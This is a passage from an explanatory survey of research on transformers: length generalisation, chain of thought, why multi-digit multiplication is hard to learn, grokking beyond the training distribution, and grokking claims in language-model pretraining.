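| 30 | 0.57 | 1.7 | 52 |
| 60 | almost 1 | 1 | 60 |

Increasing the string length from 15 to 20 reduces the total number of letters needed about 500-fold. Beyond 30, longer strings hardly help, and the same number of letters is better used for more examples. Below 15, the bound gives no guarantee.

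Henry and colleagues report that their experiments support this pattern. The bound is less useful for choosing a training length, because C can be very large. In the worst case, C grows at least in proportion to the number of layers and to the number of different values the network can calculate with, which is about 65,000 for 16-bit numbers.

### What chain of thought changes

Without written steps, a transformer can only solve problems in TC⁰, roughly those that a fixed number of parallel steps can solve at any input length. Given a long enough chain of thought, a transformer with suitable weights can carry out any computation. This result describes what transformers can represent, but doesn't show that they can learn to do so at lengths beyond their training.

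In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (April 2026), Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues proved that if a chain of thought uses a fixed set of tokens and each step has a C-RASP program, the whole task is still in TC⁰. Under Huang and colleagues' idealised learner, such a chain therefore gives no guarantee of generalising to longer inputs on problems outside TC⁰. Those probably include tracking five objects through a long series of reorderings.

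Chain of thought can still help with problems within TC⁰, such as parity. Given 1101, the network can write "even, odd, even, odd", stopping once it has written one more word than there are ones in the input. The last word is the answer. At each step the network only has to compare two counts and look at the previous word, which a C-RASP program can do.

Longer computations face two obstacles, copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest value of something that changes. Kraus and colleagues propose a remedy for each:

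- **Signpost tokens** give every memory location a unique name, so the network can find it without counting positions. They generalise index hints, but the vocabulary has to grow with the problem.
- **Value changes** replace a record such as "x = 1" with "x changed from 0 to 1". Suppose x starts at 0 and the record contains two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0. The counts alone show that x is now 1, so the network doesn't have to find the latest entry.

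With both remedies, an idealised learner can learn any computation in a way that extends to longer inputs. In experiments, transformers trained from scratch failed to extend ordinary chains of thought for parity, logical formulas and reorderings, but did better with the new formats.

### From an ideal learner to gradient descent

Huang and colleagues' theorem assumes an ideal learner that nobody could build. It fits every possible input up to the training length perfectly, using one of the simplest solutions that can. For strings of zeros and ones with up to 50 digits, that means more than two million billion inputs. Gradient descent uses only a sample of inputs and doesn't directly minimise the same measure of complexity. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights still favour simple solutions to some extent, since in wide networks they produce little position-based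 attention between distant tokens. They studied an ideal learner because guarantees for gradient descent have proved very hard to obtain.

Having a C-RASP program for a task therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular training run will succeed. Zhou, Alon and colleagues' ten addition networks performed very differently on long sums, but a theory that classifies tasks gives the same prediction for all ten.

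Limits on the ideal learner are more relevant to real training. Yang and colleagues, who proved that the required length is uncomputable, argue that if learning is hard with every string available and a perfect fit, it should be even harder with limited data and gradient descent. This is reasonable for guarantees that must cover every program, but gradient descent might still do well on a particular task because its biases happen to suit that task.

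Henry and colleagues use a somewhat more realistic learner. It picks random weights until it finds a network that fits all the training data, so it favours solutions that many different weight settings produce. Researchers think gradient descent has a similar preference. The number of examples this learner needs depends partly on how simple the correct solution is, not only on the size of the network being trained. But random guessing would take far too long for any practical network, and the proof doesn't cover the path gradient descent takes.

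## Why is multi-digit multiplication hard for transformers to learn?

Transformers can fail at multiplication even when the test numbers have no more digits than the training numbers. The main reason is that each middle digit of a product depends on most of the digits of both numbers, through sums that appear in neither the question nor the answer. Small transformers trained only on questions and answers often learn the outer digits but never the middle ones. Several changes to the training or the number format make transformers succeed, and researchers disagree about what these successes imply about the cause of the failure.

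### How the digits depend on each other

Call the digits of the first number a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃, starting from the units, and those of the second number b₀ to b₃. The product of aᵢ and bⱼ belongs in column i+j, so the sum of the products in column k is

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

The digit in column k also depends on the carry from the column to its right. If r is the carry and c is the answer digit,

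$$c_k = (s_k + r_{k-1}) \bmod 10 \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{s_k + r_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. These are the first four columns of 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965:

| Column k | Digit products | Column sum | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3×5 + 1×1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
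| 3 | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |

In the product of two four-digit numbers, the units digit depends on two input digits, whereas the fourth digit from the right depends on all eight. For example, 8331 × 5015 is 41,779,965. Changing 8331 to 8332 makes the product 41,784,980, which differs in four digits, including the fourth from the right. In the sum 8331 + 5015, the same change affects only the units digit.

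In principle the leading digit depends on all eight input digits too, but a rough estimate is usually enough to find it. Such an estimate doesn't help with the middle digits. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) suggests that language models find the leading digit by rounding, for example by treating 592 × 392 as 600 × 400.

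*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) relates the difficulty to sensitivity, the number of single changes to the input that would change a given output digit. Sensitivity is high on average for the middle digits of a product and low for the digits of a sum. In the paper's experiments, two-layer transformers trained on binary numbers of up to 16 digits failed to generalise without written intermediate steps, mainly because of the middle digits. Its theory also suggests that special positional encodings, which help greatly with addition, aren't enough for multiplication.

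### A network that learns only the outer digits

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, writing every number with its units digit first. The model got only about 1% of answers fully correct. Training for 60 epochs instead of 13 didn't help, and a 12-layer network did no better.

The two-layer network quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, and later the hundreds. It never learned the other four digits. The loss on those digits stopped falling even though they were the only remaining source of error.

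The network got about 81% of individual digits right. Getting four digits right every time and guessing the other four at random would give only 55%, so the network probably did better than guessing on the middle digits. But if it got those digits right often enough to explain the 81%, and the errors were independent, about 15% of whole answers would be right. Either the errors are spread over almost all the answers, or the digit and whole-answer accuracies don't measure quite the same thing.

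Two changes to the training solved the problem:

- **Gradually removing written steps.** At first, the training examples included the working. For 8331 × 5015, this consisted of the partial products 41,655, 83,310, 0 and 41,655,000, with running sums. Bai and colleagues then deleted eight more tokens of the working at each epoch, until only the question and answer remained. The two-layer network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps.
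- **Adding a loss for the column totals.** They trained a simple readout from two second-layer attention heads to predict the total in each column, such as 49 in the fourth column above. The network then reached 99% accuracy, without ever seeing written steps. It learned the outer digits first and the sixth digit from the right last.

So a two-layer transformer is large enough for four-digit multiplication, and 80,800 products can be enough training data. Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck because it doesn't lead the network to the necessary long-range dependencies. "Long-range" is slightly misleading, since the question and answer together take up only about two dozen tokens, and the difficulty is more in combining many digits than in reaching distant ones. Both remedies also supply intermediate results that the network must otherwise learn on its own.

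### How the successful network multiplies

Bai and colleagues found that the network trained with disappearing steps uses its two layers to build what they call an attention tree. In the first layer, each attention head typically attends to one digit from each number and stores information about the pair at the current position. In the second layer, heads attend to the earlier positions that hold the pairs needed for the next answer digit.

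To write the hundreds digit of 8331 × 5015, for example, the network needs the products 3×5, 3×1 and 1×0, plus the carry from the tens. It reads the second number as 5, 1, 0, 5, units first. When it reaches the first 5, it can store the pair for 3×5 there. It stores the pairs for 3×1 and 1×0 at the 0. The second layer then collects all three pairs.

An attention head adds a vector for one digit to a vector for the other, rather than multiplying the digits. This gives 100 possible points, one for each pair of digits. Together they form a Minkowski sum, the set of points obtained by adding every member of one set to every member of another. If the head gives one digit more weight, the points form ten clusters, each a small copy of the overall arrangement. Later parts of the network must still compute the product from the point.

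In the last layer, the representations of the ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism. One pentagon contains the even digits and the other the odd ones. A digit's position around its pentagon gives its remainder after division by 5. Parity and remainder together identify the digit. For example, 7 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 2. This structure is a version of the Fourier features found in networks that learn modular addition.

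Six Fourier terms explained 99% of the variance in the last layer and 84% in the embeddings. The 84% is less impressive than it looks, because six terms fitted to ten random numbers would explain about 56% on average.

Bai and colleagues tested which input digits each answer digit depended on by replacing one input digit at a time and measuring the change in the network's scores. In the successful network, the middle answer digits depended on the input digits that the arithmetic requires, but many of these dependencies were missing in the network trained in the ordinary way. A linear probe also recovered the column totals much more accurately from the successful network.

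### A space between the digits

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) found that a transformer could learn most of four-digit multiplication from questions and answers alone if spaces separated the digits. Each space was a separate token, so 123, padded to four digits, became "0 1 2 3". Three runs with different seeds reached 89%, 80% and 78% accuracy. Without spaces, the network reached 1%.

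A transformer predicts each token from its internal state at the previous token. Without spaces between digits, the state at one answer digit has to represent that digit and also predict the next. A space doesn't represent a digit, so the network can use its position entirely to work out the next one. Satariyan and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but haven't tested it. The spaces also give the network more positions to compute with, and might make it easier to line up the columns.

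The two studies differ in several other ways:

| | Bai and colleagues | Satariyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Layers** | 2, with a 12-layer comparison | 6 |
| **Training products** | 80,800 | 1 million, chosen to balance the number of carries |
| **Order of answer digits** | Units first | Highest digit first |
| **Ordinary format** | About 1% | 1%, from a single run |
| **With the remedy** | 100% with disappearing steps, 99% with column totals | 78% to 89% with spaces |

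The success with spaces is evidence against the claim that gradient descent and ordinary next-token training can't find the dependencies. It doesn't show that spaces would have let Bai and colleagues' two-layer network learn multiplication, since that network was shallower and trained on less than a tenth as many products. The gap between 1% and 89% may also overstate the effect of spaces, because another seed might have done better without them. Still, the gap is far larger than the differences between the three runs with spaces.

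### The carry ring

The carry is always 0 or 1 when two numbers are added, but it reached 30 in Satariyan and colleagues' multiplications. They looked for the carry in the network's states at the spaces in the answer. After the fourth of the six layers, the states at the space before the fourth digit from the right formed a ring, with the carry into that column increasing around it. By the last layer, the states were grouped by the digit the network was about to write.

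To find out whether the network uses this ring, they turned to activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal state from one example to another. Suppose two products have the same column sum of 48 but different carries into the column:

1. In the first product, the carry is 10. The total is 58 and the network writes 8.
2. In the second, the carry is 5. The total is 53 and the network writes 3.
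3. The researchers copy the state at the relevant space from the second product into the first, after one of the layers, and let the remaining layers run.
4. If that state holds the carry, the network should now write 3 in the first product.

For the fourth digit from the right, this happened in at most 11% of cases when they copied the state after the first or second layer. The share rose to 46% after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Copying the state after the sixth layer would not be a useful test, because that state alone determines the answer.

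For the fifth digit from the right, the carry first appeared at the space before the sixth digit. This makes sense because the network writes the sixth digit earlier, and that digit depends on the same carry.

The test doesn't show whether a space holds the carry or the column total, because the paired products have the same column sum. In the example, the copied state might hold 53 instead of 5. Bai and colleagues recovered the column total with their probe and supplied it with their added loss, so the two successful networks may both rely on that total. Most of the remaining errors in Satariyan and colleagues' best network were off by one, as one would expect if it sometimes got the carry slightly wrong.

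### Easy products teach the parts

An earlier experiment, in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows more directly which part of multiplication is difficult. A one-layer transformer multiplied five-digit numbers, with most of the multiplier's digits set to zero. It got 85.3% of answers right when only the multiplier's last digit could vary, but only 16.8% when the first and last digits could vary, as in 57,257 × 40,002.

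In the second case, the two partial products overlap in only two of the ten columns. The network got the digits in those columns right 40% and 29% of the time, compared with at least 85% for each of the others. It could therefore multiply by a single digit and handle most carries, but had trouble combining products that fell in the same column. When all five digits could vary, it did no better than guessing on most of the middle digits and got no answers entirely right.

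Qiu and colleagues then tried three changes, alone and together. They reversed the answer, added layers, and included more easy products in which the multiplier had only one nonzero digit:

| Change | Accuracy on five-digit products |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Reversed answer | 0% |
| More easy products | 0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers and reversed answer | 8.7% |
| More layers and more easy products | 64.9% |
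| All three | 99.9% |

An easy product such as 57,257 × 400 is one row of long multiplication, so these examples show the network the parts it has to combine. They don't include intermediate results for the harder problems. Bai and colleagues' network was deep, with 12 layers, and used reversed digits but had no extra easy examples, as in the 8.7% row. Its failure therefore conflicts less with the 99.9% result than it first appears to.

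A follow-up, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports 79.1% for more layers alone, compared with 1.6% in the table. The higher figure probably isn't the effect of depth alone, because the 2024 paper gives the same 79.1% for 12 layers in a comparison that seems to have included the extra easy products. The follow-up also reports that written steps alone raised a one-layer network from 0% to 80.2%.

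Transformers had learned much longer multiplication before either of these studies. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a language model with OpenAI's GPT-2 small design on 300,000 examples. They padded short numbers with zeros and reversed the digits of the answer. The model accurately multiplied numbers of up to 15 digits without writing out intermediate steps, but its results were unsatisfactory for numbers of up to 20 digits. The training data included numbers of different lengths, so it too contained easier problems.

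### Which digits and skills come first?

Satariyan and colleagues' networks learned the first and last digits first, then their neighbours, and the two middle digits last. This order matches the number of digit products in each column, which is greatest in the middle. Bai and colleagues' ordinary network began similarly but stopped before it reached the middle.

Overlapping products can't be the only reason for this order. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, so each column contained only one digit product. Their networks also learned from both ends towards the middle, whether the answer was written units first, highest digit first, or in one of two scrambled orders.

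Zhao and colleagues suggest that networks first learn the strongest statistical links between input and output digits, and that learning some digits then lets them use weaker links. They measured these links with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the networks' predictions, the links near both ends of the product appeared early, and the loss mainly fell as the predictions matched more of the links in the data. This supports their explanation, but the experiments in which they disrupted individual digits used addition, not multiplication.

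Transformers also learn some skills before others. When Qiu and colleagues separated the parts of multiplying by a single digit, their network first learned products without a carry, then products that create a carry, then how to use a carry, and finally chains of carries. The follow-up compares this with how people learn, whereas Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their networks' progress bore little resemblance to the method people use. Both can be right, because the part that is easiest for a network needn't be the first step of the written method.

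Skills learned at the same time can interfere with each other. Zhao and colleagues also trained a network to say which of two four-digit numbers was larger, or whether they were equal. It first learned to use the thousands digits. When it began to recognise equal numbers, it temporarily got worse on pairs that differed only in the thousands digit, apparently because their other three digits matched.

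### Is long-range dependency a mirage?

Wei argues that long-range dependency comes from writing the digits in a line and giving them to a network with a fixed number of layers, not from multiplication itself. As evidence, Wei presents a 321-parameter cellular automaton that generalised from 6-bit to 4,096-bit multiplication using only updates between neighbouring cells.

The example of 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, shows how much of the solution the grid supplies. The grid starts with all nine products of individual bits. Each update moves the values diagonally towards the first column, where values for the same binary place arrive in the same cell. Starting from the units, the five places receive totals of 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. The 2 becomes a 0 and a carry, which passes up the column to give 100011, or 35.

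The network therefore didn't have to learn which bits to multiply or which products to combine. Combining products was the hardest part for Qiu and colleagues' one-layer network. Wei also gave each cell a signal showing whether its value was odd or even, which makes carrying in binary much easier, and rounded every value after each update so that small errors couldn't build up. The network only had to learn a short rule, which Wei already knew, for moving values and carrying.

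The disagreement is partly about what counts as a long-range dependency. Information from the lowest bits still has to reach the highest, which took 4,106 updates for 4,096-bit numbers. Wei doesn't call this a long-range dependency because each update is local. Bai and colleagues describe a transformer that has to combine the same information in a few layers, and Wei accepts that the dependency is real there.

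Wei's argument is most useful as a warning against assuming that a network's difficulty comes from the task itself. The spaces support a weaker version of the argument, because adding them seems to have made the middle digits learnable while the digits stayed in a line and the transformer stayed the same. But the automaton's success doesn't explain how a transformer could find the column totals when nobody arranges the products for it.

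### What can "transformers cannot learn multiplication" mean?

Transformers can represent multiplication for numbers of a fixed length. Bai and colleagues' two-layer network multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly. For longer numbers, *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* proves that transformers with standard numerical precision can multiply integers without becoming impractically large. With low precision, their size would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input length.

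Transformers can learn multiplication from questions and answers alone, but small ones trained on random products in the ordinary format tend to get stuck before they learn the middle digits. Shen and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues, and Satariyan and colleagues all trained transformers that learned it this way, with different formats and selections of problems. Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% accuracy after fine-tuning.

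It isn't clear which change matters most, because the successful studies differ in several ways at once. A useful experiment would take Bai and colleagues' two-layer network and separately test adding spaces, easy products or more training data, with several seeds for each.

The claim that multiplication is hard for transformers can also refer to commercial language models. The UChicago Data Science Institute's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, a popular account of work by Bai and colleagues, says even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication. Bai and colleagues' experiments can't establish this, since they used small networks trained from scratch.

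Finally, "hard" can mean that transformers don't learn a method that works for numbers of any length. Accuracy on four-digit products can't show whether they have learned one.

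## Does a grokked rule hold outside the training distribution?

A grokked rule sometimes holds outside the training distribution. Transformers that grok how to compare two facts can apply the comparison to any facts they have learned, but those that grok how to chain two facts together can still fail on facts they learned individually and were never trained to chain. The difference seems to depend on where the network stores the facts.

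Experiments on modular addition can't show whether a grokked rule holds outside the training distribution, because the held-out cells come from the same table as the training cells. Inputs outside the table can't be tested either, because a network trained on addition modulo 113 has no trained token for a number like 200.

Experimenters can make the test harder by withholding cells that have something in common. *Too Big to Think* (2025) withheld 40 combinations of 5 and 7 from a transformer trained on addition and subtraction. Accuracy on familiar combinations levelled off near 98%, but the transformer got none of the 40 right, even after prolonged training.

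### Chaining facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built a task with a clearer boundary between familiar and unfamiliar. They invented 2,000 entities and linked each one to 20 others through relations such as "wife", which gave 40,000 atomic facts. Two atomic facts can be chained into an inferred fact:

1. Barack's wife is Michelle.
2. Michelle was born in 1964.
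3. Therefore, Barack's wife was born in 1964.

The network has to answer the combined question immediately, without writing down "Michelle".

Wang and colleagues trained a network on all the atomic facts, but showed it 5% of them only on their own. They combined the other 95% into inferred facts and held some of these out for testing. They then tested the network on the held-out combinations of the 95% and on combinations of the 5%.

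In the main run, an eight-layer transformer with a weight decay of 0.1 fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts had not exceeded 9.2% by then, but it became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. On combinations of reserved facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps. Larger networks needed fewer steps but also failed on combinations of reserved facts.

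The speed of grokking depended on the ratio of inferred to atomic facts in training. The main run had 7.2 inferred facts for every practised atomic fact. With a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. At that ratio, though, few combinations were left to infer. Each practised fact can be followed by about 19 others, so the training set already contained roughly 95% of the possible combinations.

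Increasing the number of entities while keeping the ratio fixed did not change the relative delay. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters, and that earlier work was wrong to emphasise a critical dataset size. But their result fits the circuit efficiency explanation for a critical dataset size. In the main run, memorising everything means storing about 314,000 facts, while a network that chains facts needs at most two copies of each atomic fact, or 80,000. Doubling the number of entities doubles both figures, so chaining keeps the same proportional advantage.

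### Why chaining fails and comparison succeeds

To find out how the network chains facts, Wang and colleagues used activation patching and the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state into scores for each token as if it were the network's final state. For "Barack, wife, born in", they found two stages:

1. The lower layers look up Barack's wife and store "Michelle" at the position of the word "wife".
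2. The upper layers combine "Michelle" with "born in" and look up 1964.

"Michelle" could already be read from the network's internal state at the end of the first stage, when the network had only just fitted its training data. During grokking, that state's influence on the answer grew. The network had probably been answering from memorised combinations and slowly built the second lookup.

The second lookup happens in the upper layers, which need their own copy of the facts because their weights differ from those of the lower layers. Suppose both facts about Barack and Michelle are reserved. The lower layers can find Michelle, but training never required the upper layers to store her birth date. The network can therefore answer "When was Michelle born?" but not the combined question.

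If this explanation is right, sharing weights between the two halves of the network should help. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, and accuracy on reserved facts did rise, though much more slowly than on practised ones.

Their comparison task used 1,000 entities, each with a value from 1 to 20 for attributes such as age. If Ann's age has the value 4 and Bo's has the value 9, the network should answer "younger" when asked to compare Ann with Bo. After grokking, the lower layers look up both values at the same time, each at the position of the person's name, and the upper layers compare them. The network therefore needs only one copy of each fact. It stores reserved facts in the same place as practised ones, and it learned to compare the reserved facts too.

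A grokked network could even compare entities whose values Wang and colleagues had withheld altogether. For example, if Ann is younger than Cy, who is 5, and Bo is older than Di, who is 7, then Ann must be younger than Bo. The network got 99.3% of these questions right. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading language models of the time, scored at most 37.3%, where guessing would give 33.3%. The comparison wasn't equal, because the small network had trained on the facts, while the language models had to find them among thousands of sentences in a prompt.

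### Grokking without the circuit

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the chaining task with transformers whose layers share weights. One network fitted its training data at about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, the logit lens began to show the correct intermediate entity for reserved facts. Accuracy on those facts settled only after a million steps.

They then trained other networks on some chains that combined reserved facts with familiar ones. When each reserved fact appeared in both positions, the network learned the same two-stage lookup within 300,000 steps. When the reserved facts appeared only in second position, accuracy on combinations of reserved facts still rose late, as in grokking, but the network did not reach the answers through the correct intermediate entity. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking", although it meets the usual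 definition of grokking, which is based only on accuracy.

The logit lens alone would be weak evidence for this distinction, because a network could represent Michelle in a form that the method can't read. A second experiment makes it more convincing. He and colleagues trained the finished networks further on 2,000 new atomic facts, mixed with old facts and old combinations, and tested whether they could chain the new facts with old ones:

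| Practice at chaining reserved facts | Intermediate entity found? | New fact first, old fact second | Old fact first, new fact second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but long training | Yes | Succeeds | Fails |
| In both positions | Yes | Succeeds | Fails |
| In second position only | No | Fails | Fails |

For example, suppose the new fact is that Barack's neighbour is Ann, and the network has already learned where Ann was born. A network with the two-stage lookup can give the birthplace of Barack's neighbour. If the new fact is Michelle's employer, the network can't give the employer of Barack's wife, even though it retrieves Michelle as his wife and has learned who employs her. To do so, it needs another long period of training or many more examples.

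The second failure is surprising because shared weights were supposed to make every fact available to both lookups. This may be because the network's internal result "Michelle" differs from its representation of the word "Michelle" in a question, so a fact learned from one isn't automatically available from the other. Whatever the cause, these networks haven't learned a chaining rule that works on every pair of facts they know.

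He and colleagues conclude that waiting for grokking is unnecessary if the training data contain enough combinations. That is reasonable for this task, but their quicker network needed less training partly because it had direct practice with the reserved facts and so had less to work out.

### New sentence structures

Late generalisation can reach beyond the training distribution in language tasks. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sentences that fit two rules. One task was to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog will sleep" into "Will the dog sleep?", which fits both "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the main clause's auxiliary to the front". Only the second rule works for "The dog that can bark will sleep", because the first would produce "Can the dog that bark will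 sleep?"

The networks quickly mastered new sentences like those in their training data, but their accuracy on new structures kept rising long afterwards. Average accuracy on questions rose from under 40% at the usual stopping point to nearly 90% by the end of training. For choosing the right verb form, it rose from under 50% to nearly 80%. A task with nested brackets showed a similar late improvement. Earlier studies had stopped training sooner and concluded that ordinary transformers fail at such tasks.

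Unlike the delay in modular addition, this one would not have shown up on an ordinary held-out set, because accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence had already levelled off. The question test was also fairly lenient, since it checked only the first word of the answer.

Depth strongly affected whether networks generalised to new structures. Murty and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 10 layers, using ten seeds for each depth, and those of intermediate depth succeeded most often. Weight norms grew at every depth and didn't distinguish the successful networks. Success was better predicted by how closely a network's computation could be approximated by a tree, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into sentences. But even networks that failed on new structures had trees close to the correct grammar, so having the right structure did not guarantee that a network would use the right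 rule.

### New coefficients

Modular arithmetic can test a network on new rules if the rule varies from problem to problem. *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) used functions of the form ax + by (mod 29). The network has to infer a and b from examples in its input. If x = 1 and y = 0 give 3, and x = 0 and y = 1 give 5, then a = 3 and b = 5, so x = 2 and y = 4 give 26.

A six-layer transformer could handle unseen pairs of coefficients only if it had trained on about 256 or more of the 841 pairs. With fewer, it could still learn to answer new questions about familiar pairs, probably by recognising which pair had produced the examples. Storing every pair becomes harder as the number of training pairs grows, which favours a general method. As the transformer got better at unseen pairs, it got worse on the training data.

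With 256 training pairs, the ability to handle unseen pairs appeared and then faded as training continued. He et al. attribute the fading to competition between memorising and generalising circuits, in which the memorising circuits eventually dominated. The ability didn't fade in smaller networks or with 512 pairs. More training therefore doesn't always favour the more general solution, and a single test at the end of the run would have missed the temporary generalisation.

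Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, used the same task with four seeds per setting. Their networks handled unseen coefficients with familiar values of x and y once they had trained on 256 pairs. When x and y were also unfamiliar, the networks succeeded only with the largest numbers of pairs, and their success depended on the share of x and y values in training.

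### Longer inputs during training

*Extrapolation by Association* trained networks on reversed addition of up to 16 digits, along with related tasks of up to 32 digits. Addition accuracy rose quickly and stayed stable for numbers of up to 16 digits, fluctuated widely during training at 17 to 32 digits, and remained low above 32. Accuracy on the longer numbers therefore did not follow the grokking pattern, in which accuracy stays low, then jumps and remains high.

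Accuracy on longer sums was similarly unstable for Zhou and colleagues, and the sudden jump they saw with reversed digits was in training accuracy.

Final results can still fall into separate groups across seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, accuracy on longer sums clustered around two values. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure instead of exact-match accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create them. But a split between finished networks doesn't show that each successful one improved suddenly.

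Longer training can make language models worse at handling long inputs. Vasylenko and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Performance was best after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, it peaked at about 44,000 steps, but scores on a set of long-text tasks later fell to almost half their maximum. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) reports a similar effect in Mamba-2, a recurrent design. Mamba-2 failed on longer texts only after training on at least 7.5 times as much data as a standard guideline recommends for its size.

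These models learned from ordinary text, so the results may not apply to addition. But the results make it risky to assume that a network that fails on longer inputs just needs more training.

### Accuracy, mechanism and reach

High held-out accuracy shows that a network can handle new examples of the kind it was trained on. It doesn't show what method the network uses, and it is little evidence of how the network will handle other kinds of example. Wang and colleagues' network was almost perfect on new combinations of practised facts but scored zero on combinations of reserved facts.

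Accuracy outside the training distribution is stronger evidence that a rule extends, but only in the direction tested. The networks with "fake grokking" did well on held-out facts but then failed to chain facts they learned later. In arithmetic, a model that succeeds at 100 digits may still fail at 200. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that models trained to track reorderings were perfectly accurate up to a length close to the training length, then failed abruptly. The cutoff depended partly on which of two mechanisms a model had learned.

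Researchers who know the mechanism can explain such limits and sometimes predict them. After Wang and colleagues found that the upper layers keep their own copy of the facts, they could explain the failure on reserved facts and make a change that reduced it. But a circuit that works on one set of inputs may lack something it needs for another. For example, the networks in He, Zhang and colleagues' study found Michelle but not her new employer. Researchers therefore still have to test a known circuit on the inputs they care about.

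## Do large language models grok during pretraining?

Language models get better at some tasks after their loss on related training text has levelled off. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) call this grokking and report it in a model with 7 billion parameters. The delay may partly come from how they grouped the data, and the model probably hadn't memorised the text the way a small network memorises an addition table.

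### What would count as grokking?

The original grokking experiments compared accuracy on training and held-out examples, but a large language model trains on most of its text only about once. Its loss on each new batch is therefore measured on text it hasn't trained on yet, so training loss and held-out loss can hardly differ. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that grokking conflicts with the usual experience of large-scale training, where test curves closely follow training curves.

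A model could still predict text well some time before it does well on a benchmark, such as a set of maths problems. But these are different tasks, and one may be harder than the other. A model also learns different kinds of text at different times, which the average loss can hide. Gning and Dohmatob warn that fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are separate events, and that similar learning curves can have different causes.

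### The OLMoE study

Li and colleagues studied OLMoE, an open language model with publicly available copies from many points in its pretraining. They took ten copies at equal intervals, about 120,000 training steps apart, and examined maths, code, common sense and organic chemistry. For each subject, they followed this procedure:

1. Draw 10,000 samples from OLMoE's training text and measure the loss on each sample in all ten copies.
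2. Call a sample memorised from the first copy at which its loss is below a threshold and within 0.05 of its final value, provided that both remain true in all later copies.
3. Fine-tune each copy lightly so that it can follow instructions, then test it on benchmark questions.
4. Date each question by the first copy from which the answers stay correct, allowing one later error. The analysis mainly covers questions that the model ends up answering correctly.
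5. Group the training samples and the questions by date, then pair the groups so that their texts are as similar in meaning as possible.

By this definition, OLMoE memorised different samples at different times. Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after it had memorised enough samples, and maths and code required more of them than the other two subjects. Li and colleagues conclude that the usual form of grokking, in which a network memorises most of its data together and later generalises on most test examples together, does not occur in language-model pretraining.

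They then looked at four pairs of groups in maths. In each pair, the loss on the training samples levelled off before accuracy on the questions jumped. The delay was longer for samples that the model memorised later. They call this "local" grokking.

### Had the model memorised the text?

Li and colleagues set the loss threshold separately for each subject so that 20% to 25% of the samples would qualify. They checked whether the choice mattered by trying thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0 on the chemistry samples. At a loss of 2.0, the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 14%, and at 1.5 about 22%. A model that could recite the text would have a loss near zero.

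A sample can even meet the definition of memorisation before the model has trained on it. Li and colleagues partly concede this, writing that such "memorization" doesn't come from overfitting or repetition and that earlier studies might have counted it as generalisation.

So the model became fairly good at predicting a kind of text and later became good at answering questions on a similar subject. One would expect this delay even without a switch from stored answers to a rule, because solving a maths problem is harder than guessing the next word of a web page about maths.

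### Could the grouping create the delay?

Much of the pattern follows from how Li and colleagues formed the groups. They grouped training samples by the checkpoint at which their loss settles, so each group's loss curve must be nearly flat from then on. They grouped questions by the checkpoint at which the model starts to answer them reliably, so each group's accuracy must jump there. The only informative part of the pattern is whether the loss settles before or after the accuracy jumps.

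Li and colleagues concentrated on training samples with early dates, because these leave more time to observe what follows. This choice also makes a delay more likely. Suppose a training group settles at the second of the ten copies, and its questions are equally likely to settle at any of the other nine. The questions will then settle later in eight cases out of nine, even if the two groups are unrelated. Pairing the groups at random would show how much of the delay comes from this choice.

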